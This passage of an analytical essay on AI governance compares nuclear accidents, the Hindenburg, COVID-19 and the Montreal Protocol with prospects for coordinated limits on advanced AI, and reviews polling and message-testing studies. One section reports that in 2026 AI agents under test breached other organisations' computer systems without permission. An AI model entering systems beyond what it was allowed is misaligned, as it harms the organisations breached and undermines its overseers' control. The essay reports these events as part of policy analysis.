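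Nuclear accidents show both patterns. Cappelen and colleagues write that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made reactors harder to build, and that the United States has built no nuclear plant from scratch since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. This probably overstates the effect of Three Mile Island. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Two new reactors also started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, though at an existing plant. The accident's most direct effect was stricter rules on operator training and emergency preparation.

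After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, Soviet officials at first blamed the operators, while Western governments could blame a Soviet design that they did not use. Italy closed its reactors after Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, but France, which had many more, kept building them. Governments found it easier to agree on a modest measure, and within five months of the explosion they had adopted a treaty that requires countries to tell one another about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

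The number of deaths does not explain which disasters end a technology. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg, an airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937, as the disaster that ended the use of airships. The fire killed 36 people, about half as many as died when the American navy's airship Akron crashed four years earlier. But newsreel cameras filmed the Hindenburg burning, and aeroplanes were about to take over its routes. People give up a technology more easily when they have a substitute, and advanced AI has no obvious one.

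Air pollution, by contrast, kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet no government treats these deaths as an emergency that justifies a ban. The deaths are spread across the year and the world, so no single event draws everyone's attention.

COVID-19 had some of the same difficulty. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. They compared outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 by counting mentions in the *New York Times* and in the record of speeches in Congress. The pandemic dominated both, but the researchers saw little sign that policymakers had learned lessons they could apply to similar dangers, though they published in early 2021, when it was too soon to be sure. In May 2025, member states of the World Health Organization adopted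 a pandemic agreement, without the United States. By then, people had argued for years about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory, explanations that point to different remedies.

DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that single events seldom lead to new policy, and that experience has to accumulate. This fits the example of the two ministers. But public attention fades quickly, so a second accident may come after people have stopped thinking about the first. Even the successes have not lasted nearly as long as a ban on advanced AI would have to. Cappelen and colleagues note that none of their cases has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

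### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* describe the main cases.

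These incidents clearly met only one of the three conditions for a warning shot that could lead to a ban. The developers themselves accepted that AI systems were responsible. But there were no reports of deaths, and Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured tests, which sounds like a fixable fault. The news also came out slowly, so there was no single day on which everyone learned of the danger. Some of Anthropic's breaches dated from April, but the company disclosed them at the end of July, and the detailed reports on OpenAI's case followed in late August.

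The incidents slightly weaken the fear that there will be no warning, since people could detect the systems' misbehavior. But a more capable system might be harder to catch.

Few pollsters have asked the same question before and after the incidents. Concern about AI rose by only two percentage points in Pew's surveys between 2025 and 2026, and the rise in demand for regulation between Annenberg's two surveys could have been due to chance. Neither comparison shows a sudden change of opinion, but neither was designed to measure the incidents' effect, and anyone who answered before July could not have been reacting to them.

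Industry leaders acted more visibly. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally.

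Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though his own company had held back a model.

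This is some of the public agreement that a warning shot is supposed to create, but it's unclear how much of it the incidents caused. Amodei also gave another reason for concern, which was that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors. The executives' agreement had the same limit as in the example of the ten laboratories. Each company could admit evaluators by itself while giving up little, but a company that slowed down would lose a lot if its rivals did not slow down too.

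President Trump rejected a slowdown. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, Axios reported, and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology. That same day, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors may still find something important, but the accord let Trump and the companies respond to public concern without accepting any limit on how fast AI develops.

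The United States and China also took a small joint step. Axios reported that after Trump met President Xi in September, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel resembles the treaty that followed Chernobyl. Rivals who disagree about how dangerous a technology is can still agree that it is useful to hear about an accident quickly, and neither has to give up anything it wants to build.

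Congress had not gone much further by the start of December. The House had its new AI caucus, but the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act still disagreed.

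## When action happens without agreement on the danger

Governments have sometimes restricted a dangerous product while scientists were still arguing about the harm it did, so broad agreement on a danger is not strictly necessary for joint action. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer. It is stronger evidence if the governments agreed on little when they signed.

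### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and they release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

The CFC industry resisted regulation. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, ran newspaper advertisements in 1975 that called the theory that CFCs destroy ozone unproven and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In 1980 producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further rules. DuPont had started to look for substitutes but cut back the search in the early 1980s, because new rules looked unlikely and few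 customers would pay more for a different gas without them.

For a while the science seemed to favour the companies. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that more than 15 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected winds or the solar cycle.

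In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont both announced support for international limits on CFCs. Historians still argue about DuPont's reasons. The Antarctic ozone hole may have worried its scientists. The company also faced a possible strict American law that would not bind its European rivals, and it could expect to profit from selling substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

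Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators had deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, and two weeks after the signing, scientists announced the first strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

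On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had supported limits for eighteen months before it accepted the case for deep cuts.

Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence improved:

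| Year | State of the evidence | Limit for rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | An Antarctic hole with no agreed cause | Halve the main CFCs by 1999 |
| 1990 | Strong proof that chlorine caused the hole, and losses over populated areas | End CFCs by 2000 |
| 1992 | Signs of faster losses in the north | End CFCs by 1996 |

Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

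### Why thin agreement was enough

The remedy was cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes American government estimates that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country took part. The benefit figure is rough because most of it came from skin cancers avoided far in the future, but an official who thought it sixty times too high should still have supported the cuts.

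Trade penalties gave doubters another reason to join. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not buy many products containing them. If, for example, joining costs a country 8 and its own cuts bring it 1 in protection, it should stay out. But if each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.2, the country should join once 36 others belong, because staying out would then cost it 7.2 in trade, more than the net cost of 7 for joining. A government that thinks the whole danger is imaginary would count no benefit from protection, but it should still join once there are 41 members, only five more.

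The Montreal Protocol gave poor countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. China and India had refused to sign the original treaty, but both joined soon after governments created the fund. Members could also deepen the cuts by a large majority vote, without negotiating a new treaty, so they didn't have to agree in 1987 on how bad the problem would become. Cheating was fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

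Still, the governments that signed had some concern about the danger. A large international assessment had warned in 1986 that continued growth in CFCs would probably deplete the ozone layer. Negotiators disagreed about how much and how soon, and about what was happening in Antarctica. The case is therefore evidence that some can act before everyone is convinced, but much weaker evidence that a treaty is possible when nobody believes in the danger.

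Advanced AI lacks the most important of these advantages, because it has no obvious substitute and giving it up would cost far more than $21 billion. Governments could copy other features, for example by refusing to sell chips to countries outside an agreement or by starting with modest limits that members can tighten by vote.

### One measure, several reasons

In a 1995 article, Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorised agreements" for cases where people accept a particular outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. People can support a law to protect endangered species because they think animals have rights, hope to find new medicines or believe God made the animals. They may never need to discuss which of these reasons is correct.

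Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide cases together despite deep disagreements. He thought that agreeing on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons saves time and lets the losing side keep its convictions. He also saw that people can agree on an outcome and all be wrong, and that a new case may expose their differences.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using the idea in AI policy. They hoped to narrow the divide between people focused on present harms and those focused on future ones. Both groups were small and needed the same officials to listen to them. Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups cooperate on measures both could accept, such as protecting public debate from AI-generated manipulation, without settling their larger dispute. They acknowledged such a pact might be fragile.

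Some measures can win support from people who disagree about the danger. One example is a rule that developers must protect their models from theft. A general may support it because he fears foreign spies, an investor because she doesn't want to lose trade secrets, and a safety researcher because she thinks a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon. Only the researcher's reason depends much on the disputed risk.

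Some evidence suggests that the public thinks this way. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six included government testing, incident reporting, a switch to turn AI off in a crisis and more local say over data centres, but not a halt. The test messages presented the policies as necessary because companies were not taking safety seriously, which may have made them easier to support.

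### Small groups that act first

A measure also needs less agreement if it needs fewer participants. In the earlier example, each of ten laboratories gains 5 by building a system, and each system exposes every laboratory to an expected harm of 2. If three of them sign a binding pact to stop, each gives up 5 but avoids 6, so all three gain even if the other seven carry on. Laboratories that think the harm is half as large would need a pact of six. A larger group can therefore make up for weaker belief, although any one laboratory would do even better by staying outside the pact while the others stop.

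Countries have acted together without agreement on the danger. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted CFCs in spray cans years before the Montreal Protocol. In 1997 more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Trade in the mines still largely stopped. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them fear for their borders.

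A very small group of companies controls the supply of equipment for making advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment. The United States restricted exports of chips and chip-making tools to China in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions the next year. The three governments were mainly concerned about military competition, so they did not need to agree about the risk of extinction. For the same reason, the controls do not limit what American companies may build.

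Joint action by a small group works well against a danger that shrinks a little each time someone stops contributing to it. It works less well against the danger from AI if the remaining developers build faster, or if one system could cause the whole catastrophe and someone outside the group is almost certain to build it.

### Which reasons move people to act on AI

If supporters can have different reasons, campaigners need to know which reasons persuade people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each theme had three messages. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

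Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest on average. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, says they came last in every demographic group, but the results place them fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

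The paper doesn't name a funder. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. So they had an interest in finding that public campaigns can work. They had less obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, since they also take catastrophic risk seriously.

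This kind of test ranks messages against one another and does not measure whether anyone acts on them. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 11. If most people find the jobs message slightly more compelling, they will consistently choose it, and the test will show a large gap. The ranking also depends on how well each message is written. For example, one line about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme.

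The 2026 essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes better evidence about action, a randomised trial in which the British research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to be scaled so that the highest result is 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14 per cent would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure isn't broken down by harm, so it doesn't show which one persuaded them.

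Social Change Lab also wants a movement on AI risk to succeed, as its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, shows. Still, extinction did badly in both tests, while the results for jobs were less consistent. Trippenbach's focus groups suggest why. People who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw a reason to contact a politician.

It is less certain why extinction does badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers that don't touch their own lives, but they admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The last explanation also fits poorly with *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. in which only 2.4 per cent of participants worried more about AI's effects on themselves than on society.

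Presentation may be part of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. A catastrophic risk can apparently hold people's attention if the story includes an identifiable person.

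### Whether fear of losing control has fallen

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports that the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. If this were right, warnings about extinction might be failing badly or even backfiring.

The citations don't support the claim. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, reports no such trend. Its 67 per cent figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. A single survey, taken in June 2025, can't measure a two-year change, so any earlier figure must have come from another source. Two of the foundation's staff co-wrote the message-testing paper, which cites the same survey and reports that concern about loss of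 control has held steady at around 60 per cent. That statement also combines different polls, so it is not good evidence of a steady trend.

Comparing polls can mislead because the result depends on which answers count as concern. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, 85 per cent of Americans were concerned in the summer of 2025, including 27 per cent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without them the figure would be 58 per cent, and 31 per cent were "extremely" concerned. Comparing one poll's broad count with another's narrow one could therefore suggest a sharp fall in concern when nobody had changed their mind.

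Repeated surveys by the same group avoid some of this. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked how many Americans are aware that AI might threaten human existence. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent a year later and then 24 per cent. By 2026 the figure had reached 34 per cent, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The earlier report calls the method rough because some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. People can also be aware of a risk without fearing it. But a rise this large makes it hard to believe the warnings have had no effect.

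AI may also have become a higher priority. Respondents to Seismic's 2025 survey ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reports a June poll in which people in countries including the United States and Vietnam put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The two polls had different respondents and different lists of issues, so they suggest a rise but don't measure it.

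### What such measures can miss

Measures that pass for other reasons may not deal with the extreme risk. A law inspired by teenagers who came to harm after long conversations with chatbots might set an age limit, which would do nothing to stop an adult from using AI to design a virus. The public may not ask for protection against that. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* notes that Seismic's respondents expected AI to do more good in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" than in any other area. (Some may have been thinking of better vaccines, which the same phrase covers.)

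A coalition whose members have different motives can also break up when one group gets what it wanted. Suppose 30 per cent of legislators support independent testing because they fear a catastrophe, and another 30 per cent because they want safer products for children. If companies offer a separate, strictly limited version for children, the second group may stop supporting testing, which would leave only 30 per cent in favour. Members may also leave if the policy's harms grow. For example, someone who backs a slowdown to protect jobs may drop it if it starts to destroy more jobs than it saves.

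Campaigners have good reasons to state the extreme risk openly, even when other reasons for action are more popular. Officials can't design a test for a danger that nobody has described to them. If campaigners who fear extinction talk only about harm to children, each may conclude that the others don't take extinction seriously, which would create the pluralistic ignorance described earlier. Opponents could also expose the hidden motive and make the campaign look dishonest. Openness may have little downside, since reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A message that fails with the public can also succeed with legislators. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, despite its title, reports that a three-person team at ControlAI used extinction risk to win public support for AI safety measures from more than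 a hundred British parliamentarians.

Defenders of partial measures reply that such measures build institutions and allies. Trippenbach and colleagues list testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers as rules that could first cover everyday harms and later catastrophic ones. They compare this with how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. An office that investigates chatbot accidents would already have trained staff and legal powers, and a short amendment could add dangerous capabilities to its duties.

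Britain provides a precedent for the first half of this argument. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online, helped produce the Online Safety Act of 2023. Ministers can add offences to it without passing a new act. So far, though, it has expanded to cover other harms to individuals, and nobody has shown that such a law will expand to cover an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns may stall at age limits and symbolic bans. Whether they do probably depends more on how legislators write a law than on what prompted it, since a duty to test models can expand in a way that an age limit can't.

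### Data centres as a test

Local opposition to data centres is now the largest case of resistance to AI that doesn't depend on belief in catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states, more than double the number at the start of 2026. It reports that these groups stalled $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The groups complain about electricity bills, water, noise and lost land.

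The essay contrasts a Pennsylvania petition, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped one project, with a London march against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching, but only the petition stopped anything.

The opposition's effect on dangerous AI is less clear. A delayed project is counted at its full value even if building starts a year later, and a developer refused in one county can go to another, or to a country with weaker safety rules. Having fewer data centres would slow the training of larger models, but the remaining ones could still be used to train a dangerous model. Payments to residents can also end their opposition. If a data centre would add $200 a year to each household's bills and its owner pays each household $300, many residents will have no reason left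 to object, even though the payment does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

The objection holds up fairly well here, and the reply has only partial support so far. Waging Nonviolence (2025) argued that local fights over AI remained scattered and dealt with specific harms rather than the larger risks. Local groups have multiplied since then, giving people who want AI rules some potential allies. But these groups asked for control over land and power, and there is little sign that many have taken up the safety of AI models. A better test will come when legislators who oppose data centres have to vote on audits and incident reporting.
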